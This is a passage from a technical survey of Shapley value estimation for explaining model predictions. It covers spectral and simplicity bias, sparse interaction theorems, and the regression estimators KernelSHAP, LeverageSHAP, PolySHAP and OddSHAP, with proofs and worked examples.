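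Hahn and Rofin's theorem doesn't exclude interactions of fixed order. If the average order is three, the bound goes to zero as the input gets longer, and transformers do learn parities of a few bits well. Butler and colleagues cite the theorem as establishing that transformers are low-degree, but it only shows that transformers with very high average order are fragile. It covers encoders such as DistilBERT, not decoders such as Llama, and it describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it.

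Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, with labels from a random function. On the full set of strings, the trained networks had lower sensitivity than the original functions, and sensitivity fell as the training set shrank. This suggests that, at least for short inputs, transformers fill gaps in their data with lower-order functions. However, a model that writes out intermediate steps can compute a high-order function through a series of low-sensitivity steps. For example, it can compute parity one bit at a time, even though the final answer depends on every bit. A value function based on an answer reached through written reasoning could therefore have high-order interactions.

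### Simplicity bias

Another explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew parameters at random, up to ten billion times, for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The network can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions of seven bits, but some came up far more often than others, with estimated probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude. All the frequent functions had short descriptions. A short description does not guarantee low order, since the parity of all seven bits is easy to describe and has order seven. However, a function's probability also correlated with measures of its sensitivity.

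*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) studies the Fourier coefficients of fully connected networks with random weights, in the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer. On binary inputs, the expected square of a coefficient depends only on its order, and it never increases from one even order to the next or from one odd order to the next. For networks with ReLU activation, most of the energy is at low orders. For deep networks with a sigmoid-shaped activation and large weights, the bias toward low orders can disappear, and the random function looks like white noise. Every coefficient then has the same expected energy, so the middle orders have the most energy in total because they contain the most sets.

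Later work extends the result but also shows its limits. Gorji and colleagues found in 2023 experiments that networks of ordinary width are also less likely to learn high-order terms. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found some spectral bias in common architectures even without gradient descent, and notes that earlier studies of random networks covered only ReLU networks with binary inputs or outputs. Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks tend to learn the lowest-degree function that fits their data. Hahn and Rofin note that the proofs for this proposal covered two simplified types of network, and that the evidence for transformers came from three example functions.

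Even where the bias holds, it explains low order better than it explains sparsity. In the networks that Yang and Salman analyzed, all coefficients of the same order have the same expected energy, so with 100 inputs, the second-order energy is spread over 4,950 pairs. Gorji and colleagues argue that low degree implies sparsity by counting the possible sets of inputs, but for 100 inputs and interactions up to order three, there are 166,751 such sets. If only about 200 coefficients matter, the reason must be what the network learned from its data.

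### From all inputs to one masked input

These results about networks are averages over all binary inputs, and a single input and its masked versions make up only a small part of those. If a predictor has no interactions above order $k$, neither do its value functions when background rows fill in the missing features, as with FourierSHAP. If the predictor's energy above order $k is only small, rather than zero, the energy of its value functions above order $k$ is also small, but only on average over uniformly random explained inputs and background rows.

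Real inputs are not uniformly random. Suppose a predictor with 40 binary features returns the parity of the last 20 when the first 20 all equal 1, and returns 0 otherwise. Only about one in a million uniformly random inputs meets this condition, so the predictor's total energy is about one millionth, and adding it to a low-order predictor would hardly change the spectrum. But if every real input has ones in the first 20 positions, every value function computed from real inputs includes the parity term. If the background row differs from the explained input in all of the last 20 features, this term appears as an interaction of order 20.

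The formula in Morales, which gives Shapley values in terms of the predictor's Fourier coefficients, assumes that missing features are replaced by independent random draws. Replacing them with mask tokens violates this assumption. BERT's pretraining hides about 15% of the words in a text, while a random coalition hides about half, and Llama is trained to predict the next word in ordinary text. The training data therefore provide little information about how these models should respond to most coalitions.

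The work on sensitivity may still be relevant, because it concerns the architecture. Under masking, each position is like a bit, since it holds either its word or a mask. If highly sensitive functions occupy little of the parameter space, a network whose training never rewarded sensitivity to masks would be unlikely to have it. This extension is only plausible, because Hahn and Rofin prove their theorem for strings of two symbols, not for texts in which every position has a different word.

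### A theorem about masked inputs

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, avoid this gap by working directly with the masked versions of one input. Let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $f(S)-f(\emptyset)$ over all coalitions of size $m$. They assume three conditions:

1. All Möbius coefficients above some order $K<d$ are zero.
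2. The average output never falls as more players are present, so $\bar u(m')\le\bar u(m)$ for $m'\le m$.
3. Masking does not reduce the average output too quickly, so $\bar u(m')\ge(m'/m)^p\,\bar u(m)$ for some constant $p>0$.

From these they derive that $A_k$, the sum of all Möbius coefficients of order $k$, grows at most like $d^{\,p+\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a correction that the theorem also bounds. To get from the sum to a count, they need to know how far positive and negative coefficients cancel. Let $\eta_k$ be $A_k$ divided by the sum of the absolute values. If $N_k$ coefficients have a magnitude of at least $\tau$, then $\tau N_k$ is at most the sum of the absolute values, which is $|A_k|/|\eta_k|$. Hence

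$$N_k=O\!\left(\frac{d^{\,p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta_k|}\right).$$

The weak point is the cancellation factor $\eta_k$, because the conditions restrict only averages. Suppose there are 100 players and $f(S)=|S|$, plus an interaction of $+c$ or $-c$ for each of the 4,950 pairs, with equal numbers of each. The pair terms cancel when averaged over coalitions of a given size, so $\bar u(m)=m$ and all three conditions hold with $K=2$ and $p=1$, even though every pair interacts. Since $\eta_2=0$, the formula sets no limit on the number of pair interactions. The same construction works at order five, where there are about 75 million sets. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes much higher when effects nearly cancel, but consider this an extreme case. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states the bound without the cancellation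 factor and puts the exponent of $d$ at 1.9 to 2.2. Since the number of pairs also grows as $d^2$, the bound is informative only from about order three.

To test the theorem, the 2023 paper evaluated three language models on 1,000 sentences. In each sentence, it masked different subsets of ten selected words and left the other words unmasked, which gives 1,024 possible interactions. The value function was the log-odds of the correct output. The table gives the average number of interactions whose magnitude exceeded 5% of the largest one.

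| Model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Interactions above the threshold | Upper bound | Interactions where condition 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 | 66 |

The measured $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5, so condition 3 seems reasonable for these models. For condition 1, Ren and colleagues set $K=9$, which assumes only that the interaction among all ten words is zero. The interaction counts were far below the bound, and sentences that failed condition 2 also had few interactions. So the theorem is consistent with the observed sparsity but explains only part of it.

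The theorem also concerns Möbius coefficients, and one of order $k$ contributes to $2^k$ Fourier coefficients. Thirty ANDs of eight words each, with no words in common, would have 7,650 non-constant Fourier coefficients. These coefficients would have little energy unless the ANDs had large effects, because an AND of eight words with effect $c$ adds only about $c^2/256$ to the variance. Butler and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues for the claim that transformers have sparse spectra, but sparsity in the Fourier basis follows only if the salient Möbius interactions also have low order.

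### Objections to the conditions

Criticism of these conditions from other groups is hard to find, and the clearest reservations come from Ren and colleagues themselves. They list cases where the interactions are not sparse, including noisy outputs, periodic functions, parity tasks and ORs of many features. They argue that parity is not typical of classification and that one can treat a large OR, such as "any of these patches is blue", as a single concept. The 2024 paper therefore splits the output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of absolute interactions. This handles large ORs, but it also biases the procedure toward a sparse result.

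*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, 2024), from the same group, concedes that interactions found in one network may not generalize, which makes it hard to regard them as faithful descriptions of what the network has learned. It proposes extracting only the interactions shared by several networks trained for the same task. This addresses how to interpret the interactions, but it does not show whether the conditions hold.

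Condition 1 also assumes much of what needs explaining, namely that the highest-order interactions are absent. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* defends this assumption by arguing that such interactions usually represent complex, overfitted patterns that a well-trained network is unlikely to learn. Ren et al. (2024) tracked interactions during training in several image, text and point-cloud models. Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. Training first removed most of these and strengthened the low-order ones, then gradually added higher-order ones. This second phase began around when the gap between training and test loss started to grow.

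The early dominance of medium orders doesn't necessarily contradict simplicity bias, because the two are measured differently. Ren and colleagues add up the strengths of all salient interactions of each order, and ten image patches form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. The Möbius basis also multiplies Fourier coefficients of order $k$ by $2^k$, which makes small high-order coefficients look much larger. The later phase suggests that the order of a model's interactions depends partly on how long it trains, and that an overfitted model may have more high-order interactions than a well-trained one with the same architecture.

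## Why does regression return Shapley values at all?

A linear regression computes a model's Shapley values exactly if it uses particular weights and includes the model's output on every coalition. The value function doesn't have to be sparse, low-order or close to linear, so this works even for an overfitted model with many high-order interactions.

### The least-squares theorem

The regression fits an additive function, in which each player adds a fixed amount to any coalition it joins:

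$$g(S)=f(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}a_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i=f([d])-f(\emptyset).$$

These conditions make $g$ exact on the empty and full coalitions. It may be wrong on all the others, and we choose the amounts $a_i$ to minimize the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}w_{|S|}\bigl(f(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2,\qquad w_\ell=\frac{1}{\ell\,(d-\ell)\binom{d}{\ell}}.$$

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau proved in 1988 that the best amounts are the Shapley values of $f$, whatever $f$ is.

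Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a modern proof with matrices, but we can also prove the theorem by comparing two players at a time. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of credit from player $j$ to player $i$ must leave the error unchanged. The move affects $g$ only on coalitions that contain exactly one of the two players. The weighted sum of $f-g$ over coalitions with $i$ but not $j$ must therefore equal the sum over coalitions with $j$ but not $i$. If $R$ runs over the coalitions that contain neither player, this means

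$$\sum_{R}w_{|R|+1}\bigl[f(R\cup\{i\})-f(R\cup\{j\})\bigr]=(a_i-a_j)\sum_{R}w_{|R|+1}.$$

On the right, each of the $d-1$ possible sizes of $R$ contributes $1/(d(d-1))$, so the weights sum to $1/d$. Multiplying by $d$ gives

$$a_i-a_j=\sum_{R}\frac{|R|!\,(d-|R|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl[f(R\cup\{i\})-f(R\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

Subtracting the formula for $\phi_j$ from the formula for $\phi_i$ gives the same right-hand side, so $a_i-a_j=\phi_i-\phi_j$ for every pair of players. Both sets of numbers also add up to $f([d])-f(\emptyset)$, so $a_i=\phi_i$ for every player and for any $f$.

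It does depend on the weights. With equal weights and no constraints, the best amounts are the Banzhaf values instead.

### A poor fit with the right coefficients

Suppose there are three players and $f=x_1x_2$, which is 1 if players 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. Call the three amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $a+b+c=1$. All six weights equal 1/6, so we can leave them out.

| Coalition | $f$ | $g$ | Squared error |
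|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1\}$ | 0 | $a$ | $a^2$ |
| $\{2\}$ | 0 | $b$ | $b^2$ |
| $\{3\}$ | 0 | $c$ | $c^2$ |
| $\{1,2\}$ | 1 | $a+b=1-c$ | $c^2$ |
| $\{1,3\}$ | 0 | $a+c=1-b$ | $(1-b)^2$ |
| $\{2,3\}$ | 0 | $b+c=1-a$ | $(1-a)^2$ |

The total is $a^2+(1-a)^2+b^2+(1-b)^2+2c^2$. Minimizing over each variable separately gives $a=b=1/2$ and $c=0$, which add up to 1 as required. These are the Shapley values, since players 1 and 2 share the credit equally and player 3 never matters.

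The fit predicts $f$ poorly. It is off by 1/2 on four of the six coalitions, and its total squared error is the same as predicting 0 for all six would give. Over all eight coalitions, weighted equally, its $R^2$ is 1/3, while the best additive function reaches 2/3.

The coefficients are nevertheless correct because the errors balance. The sum of $f-g$ over the coalitions that contain a given player is −1 for each of players 1, 2 and 3, so shifting credit from one player to another would not improve the fit.

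### Sampling turns the misfit into noise

With 100 players we cannot evaluate every coalition. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, draws $m$ coalitions with probability proportional to $w_{|S|}$ and solves the same constrained least-squares problem on the sample.

When we sample only some of the coalitions, the errors no longer balance. If we evaluate only $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ in the example, the squared error is $a^2+b^2+2c^2$, and the best amounts are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Player 3 gets a fifth of the credit although it never affects the output. The interaction between players 1 and 2 causes this error. If $f$ were additive, $g$ could match it on every coalition. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) note in *Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP is then exact once the sampled coalitions determine all the coefficients.

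When $f$ is not additive, the part that $g$ cannot fit acts like noise in the regression. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the estimation error is approximately normal for large samples and shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. The covariance of the estimates is approximately

$$\frac1m\,J^{-1}IJ^{-1},$$

where $J$ depends only on the sampling distribution and $I$ is an average in which the squared misfit $(f-g)^2$ multiplies each coalition's contribution. They checked the formula on a function of four players, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, and it predicted the spread of the estimates well from 256 draws upwards. But four players have only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so 256 draws repeat each about 18 times on average. The test does not show how accurate the formula is when $m$ is far below $2^d$.

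Repeated draws can also leave KernelSHAP inaccurate even after more than $2^d$ draws. Sampling without replacement avoids this and returns the exact Shapley values once the sample includes every coalition.

Researchers once worried that KernelSHAP might be biased, so Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, constructed an unbiased version. The least-squares solution involves a matrix that records how often each pair of players appears together. KernelSHAP computes this matrix from the sample, while the unbiased version uses its exact expected value. In 250 runs on a prediction from census income data, KernelSHAP's error came almost entirely from variance, and that variance was much lower than the unbiased version's. Covert and Lee therefore recommended KernelSHAP.

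The additive case suggests why. KernelSHAP computes its matrix and its outputs from the same sampled coalitions, so for an additive function the sampling errors cancel and it reproduces the function exactly. The unbiased version uses the exact matrix but still samples the outputs, so its estimates vary even when the function is additive.

Covert and Lee left open whether KernelSHAP is exactly unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich answer that it is not, because a random sample may not determine a unique solution, which leaves the estimator without a well-defined average. This matters little in practice, since one can draw more coalitions.

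### The LeverageSHAP guarantee

Results for large samples do not tell us how many evaluations are enough. Musco and Witter give such a result for LeverageSHAP, a modification of KernelSHAP that draws coalitions according to their leverage scores. The leverage score of a coalition measures how much its output can sway the full regression. In this regression it equals

$$\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}},$$

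so the scores of all coalitions of one size add up to 1. LeverageSHAP can therefore draw a size between 1 and $d-1$, each equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. It adjusts the weights in the regression to compensate for the new probabilities. With 100 players, KernelSHAP spends about 20% of its draws on coalitions of size 1 or 99, and LeverageSHAP about 2%.

For any $f$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted error of LeverageSHAP's fit is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible error if the expected number of evaluations is

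$$m=O\!\left(d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\right).$$

A nearly optimal fit also has nearly correct coefficients. In this regression, the excess error of a fit is exactly $1/d$ times the squared distance between its coefficients $\hat\phi$ and the Shapley values. Hence

$$\sum_{i}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\,d\sum_{0<|S|<d}w_{|S|}\bigl(f(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2,$$

where $g$ is the best additive fit. Musco and Witter express the same bound relative to the size of the Shapley values, as $\varepsilon\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$. The misfit term $\gamma$ is the weighted squared error of $g$ divided by the variance of the Shapley values across players. In the example $f=x_1x_2$, the error is 1/6 and the variance is 1/18, so $\gamma=3$.

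The bound does not include the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients of $f$. A function with thousands of tiny interactions can have a smaller $\gamma$ than a function with one large interaction. Because the theorem leaves the constants unspecified, it can't be used to calculate how many evaluations are needed. It does show that, for a given $\gamma$ and accuracy, the number needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of players. Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved finite-sample guarantees that also cover KernelSHAP.

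Musco and Witter measured $\gamma$ for boosted trees on four small tabular datasets with 4 to 12 features. Its median ranged from 0.14 to 0.40 across the datasets, and at least three quarters of the values on each were below 1. KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP were less accurate on artificial value functions with larger $\gamma$, so the term is not just a by-product of the proof. They did not measure $\gamma$ for neural networks, whose outputs are often further from additive.

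In extreme cases $\gamma$ is so large that the guarantee is useless. Suppose there are 30 players and $f$ equals 1 on a single coalition of 15 players and 0 everywhere else. Then $\gamma$ is about 155 million. The Shapley values are tiny but not zero, and we are unlikely to learn anything about them unless we evaluate that coalition. Musco and Witter point out that, for the same reason, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small relative error in every individual Shapley value of an arbitrary function.

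Their proof applies to a version of LeverageSHAP that includes each pair of complementary coalitions independently at random. The released software instead fixes the number of coalitions of each size. They expect the guarantee to carry over to the software but have not proved it.

### Odd and even parts

Most implementations of these methods use paired sampling, which also evaluates the complement $S^c=[d]\setminus S$ of every sampled coalition. In the experiments of Musco and Witter, pairing reduced the squared error of LeverageSHAP by a factor of roughly four or more. Covert and Lee had proposed pairing for KernelSHAP in 2021. They proved that it lowers the variance of their unbiased version for functions that meet a certain condition, but could not find a comparable condition for KernelSHAP itself. The later explanation starts by splitting the value function into two parts:

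$$f_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{f(S)-f(S^c)}2,\qquad f_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{f(S)+f(S^c)}2.$$

The odd part changes sign when we replace a coalition by its complement, and the even part stays the same. Their sum is $f$.

The even part has zero Shapley values. To see this, take a coalition $S$ without player $i$, and let $R$ be the coalition of all players that are neither in $S$ nor equal to $i$. The complement of $R\cup\{i\}$ is $S$, and the complement of $R$ is $S\cup\{i\}$. Therefore

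$$f_{\text{even}}(R\cup\{i\})-f_{\text{even}}(R)=-\bigl[f_{\text{even}}(S\cup\{i\})-f_{\text{even}}(S)\bigr].$$

The marginal contributions of $i$ to $S$ and to $R$ cancel because they have the same weight in the Shapley formula. The weights are equal because $|R|=d-1-|S|$ and $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$ does not change when we swap $|S|$ and $d-1-|S|$. By linearity, $f$ and $f_{\text{odd}}$ have the same Shapley values.

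This agrees with the Fourier formula for Shapley values, which has no even-order terms. Replacing $S$ by its complement multiplies $\chi_T(S)$ by $(-1)^{|T|}$, so the odd part contains exactly the interactions of odd order.

For $f=x_1x_2$, the complement has the value $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$, and the odd part is

$$f_{\text{odd}}=\frac{x_1x_2-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)}{2}=\frac{x_1+x_2-1}{2}.$$

This function is additive, and its coefficients are the Shapley values 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A regression on the odd part alone would fit exactly.

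### How pairing separates the two parts

Paired sampling has the same effect as regressing on the odd part. Let $r=f-g$ be the error of the fit, with odd part $r_{\text{odd}}$ and even part $r_{\text{even}}$. The error is $r_{\text{even}}+r_{\text{odd}}$ on $S$ and $r_{\text{even}}-r_{\text{odd}}$ on $S^c$. Both coalitions have the same weight, and when we add their squared errors the cross terms cancel:

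$$r(S)^2+r(S^c)^2=2\,r_{\text{odd}}(S)^2+2\,r_{\text{even}}(S)^2.$$

The total error is then a sum of two terms that we can minimize separately. For an additive $g$, the even part is the constant $(f(\emptyset)+f([d]))/2$, which the constraints already fix. The coefficients affect only the odd term, so paired KernelSHAP minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}w_{|S|}\Bigl(\bigl[f(S)-f(S^c)\bigr]-\Bigl[\sum_{i\in S}a_i-\sum_{i\notin S}a_i\Bigr]\Bigr)^2.$$

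Adding any even function to $f$ leaves the differences $f(S)-f(S^c)$ unchanged, and therefore the estimates too.

Suppose we evaluate $\{1\}$ and its complement $\{2,3\}$ in the example, along with $\{2\}$ and its complement $\{1,3\}$. The output is 0 on all four, so the difference within each pair is zero and the fit requires $a=b+c$ and $b=a+c$. Together with $a+b+c=1$, this gives $a=b=1/2$ and $c=0$. These are the exact Shapley values, whereas the fit to the unpaired sample of four coalitions gave player 3 a fifth of the credit.

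Pairing also improves the LeverageSHAP guarantee. Since the paired estimates are the same for $f$ and $f_{\text{odd}}$, we can apply the bound to $f_{\text{odd}}$. The error then depends only on how far $f_{\text{odd}}$ is from additive, that is, on interactions of order three, five and so on. For $f=x_1x_2$, the misfit term falls from 3 to 0.

### From pairs of players to all even orders

The theory of pairing developed in three steps within about a year. Permutation sampling, another estimator of Shapley values, adds the players one at a time in random order and credits each with its marginal contribution. Pairing also uses the same order in reverse. The SHAP manual had stated that permutation sampling with pairing is exact if a function has no interactions above order two. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this, showed that a single permutation with its reverse is enough, and proved the corresponding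 result for paired KernelSHAP.

With 100 players, regression can compute the Shapley values from 200 evaluations: 99 suitable pairs of complementary coalitions, plus the empty and full coalitions. The function may have nonzero interactions for all 4,950 pairs of players, and these can be large. Estimating them all would take thousands of evaluations, but their contributions cancel in the difference between each coalition's value and its complement's. Regression is therefore exact with few evaluations here, although the function is low-order but not sparse.

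Functions with higher-order interactions need more evaluations. Suppose there are four players and $f=x_1x_2x_3$, so player 4 never matters. We evaluate $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ with their complements, and the output is always 0. Paired KernelSHAP then gives each player 1/4, although the Shapley values are 1/3 for the first three and 0 for player 4. Permutation sampling always gives player 4 zero, because all its marginal contributions are zero. Mayer and Wüthrich prefer paired permutation sampling because it has a related property, additive recovery, which paired KernelSHAP lacks. But permutation sampling can also be far off for the other players. In this example, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse give estimates of 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0 for players 1 to 4.

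Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extended the result to functions of any order. They showed that paired KernelSHAP returns the same Shapley values as a regression that also has a coefficient for every pair of players, if both use the same paired sample. This holds even if $f$ has higher-order interactions that neither can fit. The exactness result of Mayer and Wüthrich follows, because the larger regression fits a function of order two perfectly.

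The proof in *PolySHAP* requires a sample large enough to determine all the coefficients of the larger regression. With 100 players, that regression has 5,050 coefficients besides the constant, while KernelSHAP can run with little more than 100 evaluations. In the paper's experiments, paired regressions up to order three and up to order four also gave the same Shapley values as each other. *PolySHAP* conjectures that this holds for every odd order and the next even order, but its proof constructs the two solutions explicitly and does not extend easily to higher orders.

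Fumagalli and colleagues proved the conjecture in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* using the split into odd and even parts. The squared error separates for any class of surrogates that contains the odd and even parts of each of its members. All functions up to a given order form such a class. When $k$ is odd, going from order $k$ to $k+1$ adds only Fourier terms of even order. With a paired sample, these terms change the even part of the fit but not the odd part, so the Shapley values stay the same. The theorem also covers samples too small to determine a unique solution.

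### When pairing doesn't help

Fumagalli and colleagues caution that pairing does not always reduce the error. The paired regression gets only $m/2$ differences from $m$ evaluations, and having fewer independent observations increases the variance.

Pairing each coalition with its complement can waste evaluations, as with the majority function of three players. Exactly one of $S$ and $S^c$ contains at least two players, so $f(S) + f(S^c) = 1$, and evaluating $S^c$ after $S$ adds no information. Apart from a constant, the function is odd, so pairing has no even part to remove.

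Let $O$ be the average squared misfit of the odd part under the sampling distribution, and $E$ that of the even part. For large samples, the variance of the estimates is roughly proportional to $(O+E)/m$ without pairing and to $O/(m/2)=2O/m$ with pairing. Pairing therefore reduces the variance if $E$ is greater than $O$.

This seems to be common, judging by the energy shares estimated from Kang and colleagues' regressions. For the shortest film reviews and HotpotQA questions, the even orders hold more energy than the odd orders above one, even if we count all the unexplained energy as odd. These shares are only a rough guide, because they weight all coalitions equally, unlike the regression here. But in the experiments of Fumagalli and colleagues, paired sampling was more accurate on all the value functions they tested.

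## How much do sparse interactions improve the regression?

Paired sampling removes the even-order interactions from the regression, but interactions of order three, five and so on still act as noise. We can reduce this noise by giving some of these interactions their own coefficients, so that the surrogate fits more of the value function. With 100 players there are 161,700 triples, far more than the model calls we can usually make. The gain therefore depends on how many extra terms the regression needs and whether we can find the right ones.

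### Why extra terms leave the answer correct

Suppose we fit a surrogate with a coefficient for each individual player and for any other sets we choose, using the same weights $w_{|S|}$ as before and requiring it to match $f$ on the empty and full coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues proved in *PolySHAP* that if we evaluate every coalition, this larger surrogate has exactly the same Shapley values as $f$.

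The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Let $b$ be the best surrogate in the larger class, and let $a$ be any additive function that matches $f$ on the empty and full coalitions. Because $b$ is the best fit, its error $f-b$ is orthogonal to every change we could make within the class, including the change from $b$ to $a$. Hence

$$\sum_S w_{|S|}\bigl(f(S)-a(S)\bigr)^2=\sum_S w_{|S|}\bigl(f(S)-b(S)\bigr)^2+\sum_S w_{|S|}\bigl(b(S)-a(S)\bigr)^2.$$

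The first sum on the right does not depend on $a$, so the additive function closest to $b$ is also the one closest to $f$. By the least-squares theorem, $b$ and $f$ therefore have the same Shapley values, namely the coefficients of that additive function.

The estimate's error disappears when the sample includes every coalition, even if the function is not sparse and the extra sets are unimportant. On a small sample, a poor choice of sets can make the estimate less accurate.

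Adding one well-chosen interaction can make the regression exact for the function $f=x_1x_2x_3$ of four players. Suppose we evaluate $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ with their complements, and the empty and full coalitions. The additive regression gives 0.3 to each of the first three players and 0.1 to player 4, who never affects the output. If we add the parity function of $\{1,2,3\}$, the odd part of the surrogate has five coefficients. The four pairs and the constraint on the total give five equations, and their only solution yields the correct Shapley values of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. With all 16 coalitions, both regressions would give the exact Shapley values.

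### When extra terms reduce the error

Each extra term can lower the misfit, but the same sample then has to determine more coefficients. The guarantee for LeverageSHAP carries over to the larger regression if we replace the number of players by the number of coefficients $d'$ in the formula for the required evaluations. The weighted error of the fit is again at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible error. Since fitting an additive function to two surrogates cannot increase the distance between them, the Shapley estimates $\hat\phi_i$ then satisfy

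$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\,d\sum_Sw_{|S|}\bigl(f(S)-b(S)\bigr)^2.$$

The theorem assumes we draw coalitions according to the leverage scores of the larger regression. These scores have no known simple formula, so in practice Fumagalli and colleagues used LeverageSHAP's scores, after observing little difference between the two.

A rule of thumb from ordinary regression gives a better idea of the cost. With $n$ random observations and $p$ coefficients, the variance of each estimated coefficient is roughly proportional to

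$$\frac{\text{misfit}}{n-p}.$$

If $p$ is a tenth of $n$, the extra coefficients raise the variance by only about 11%. If $p$ is half of $n$, they double it, and as $p$ approaches $n$ the variance grows without bound. Adding terms therefore lowers the variance as long as they reduce the misfit by a larger fraction than they reduce the number of spare observations, $n - p$. In a paired regression, $n$ is the number of pairs, $m/2$, and $p$ counts only the odd-order terms.

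*PolySHAP* reports a much larger error when the regression has almost as many coefficients as evaluations. For a model with 79 health features, the regression on all single players and pairs had 3,160 coefficients, and the unpaired sample had 3,174 evaluations. The mean squared error of the Shapley values was 0.24, compared with 0.012 for the additive regression and 0.005 for a regression with only half of the pairs.

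### PolySHAP: every interaction up to a fixed order

PolySHAP uses the Möbius basis and usually includes every set up to some order $k$. It samples coalitions, solves the constrained regression and divides each fitted coefficient equally among the members of its set. It assumes that low-order terms capture much of the function, but not that only a few of them matter.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on 15 value functions with 8 to 101 players, explaining 30 predictions for each. Ten came from random forests trained on tabular data, and five from neural networks for images or text. Under paired sampling, adding all pairs made no difference, as the theory predicts, so any improvement had to come from triples. The table lists the mean squared error of the estimated Shapley values for some of the smaller problems.

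| Value function | Players | No interactions | Half of the triples | All triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires (random forest) | 13 | $4.9\times10^{-3}$ | $1.7\times10^{-3}$ | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Real estate (random forest) | 15 | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $5.3\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Vision transformer (images) | 16 | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | $7.9\times10^{-6}$ | $5.7\times10^{-6}$ |

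For the two random forests, including all triples cuts the error by factors of about 11,000 and 1,900. Including only half of them achieves only a small part of this reduction, because the omitted half still acts as noise. For DistilBERT, including half of the triples gives a lower error than including all of them. We would expect this if many triples remove too little misfit to justify their coefficients.

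PolySHAP does not choose the half by importance. Fumagalli and colleagues leave the detection of important interactions to future work.

The regression takes too long to solve on larger problems. The time is proportional to $m(d')^2$, or about $d^{2k}m$ when all sets up to order $k$ are included. With 101 players and $k=3$, there are 171,801 coefficients. Determining them requires at least that many evaluations, and solving the regression takes on the order of $5\times10^{15}$ operations. For problems with 60 or more players, *PolySHAP* could therefore include only a small number of triples, and the improvements were modest.

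### OddSHAP: a selection of odd interactions

OddSHAP, the estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, is designed to find the important terms and leave out the rest. It works as follows:

1. Draw coalitions in complementary pairs, with all coalition sizes equally likely, and evaluate the model on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs and compute the trees' Fourier coefficients, as in ProxySPEX.
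3. Keep the odd-order interactions with the largest coefficients, so that the regression has about $m/10$ terms including the $d$ single players.
4. Estimate the coefficients of these terms again, by a weighted regression on the odd part of $f$.
5. Return the Shapley values of the fitted function.

The trees only select which interactions to include. The regression discards their coefficient estimates and always includes a term for each individual player, so the theorem about larger surrogates applies whichever interactions the trees select. If the trees miss an important interaction, it remains as noise.

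The constraints on the regression have a simple form in the Fourier basis. Every parity function equals 1 on the empty coalition, and those of odd order equal −1 on the full coalition. The constant term $F(\emptyset)$ and the odd coefficients must therefore satisfy

$$F(\emptyset)=\frac{f([d])+f(\emptyset)}2,\qquad \sum_{|T|\ \text{odd}}F(T)=-\frac{f([d])-f(\emptyset)}2.$$

Each odd interaction $T$ contributes a total of $-2F(T)$ to the Shapley values of its members, so the second constraint makes the estimates add up to exactly $f([d])-f(\emptyset)$, even for a small sample.

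With 101 players and 11,126 evaluations, the regression has about 1,100 terms and 5,563 observations. Fitting it takes several billion operations, which a laptop can handle. But the number of terms grows with $m$, so the time grows as $m^3$. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions for large budgets.

With $m$ evaluations and $d$ players, OddSHAP includes $m/10-d$ interactions. At $m=10d$ it has none and is the same as LeverageSHAP, while at $m=100d$ it has nine per player. Below $10d$, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees, which may not approach the correct values as the sample grows. To include even one interaction when explaining a 1,000-word review, OddSHAP needs more than 10,000 evaluations.

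### A design that sets high orders to zero

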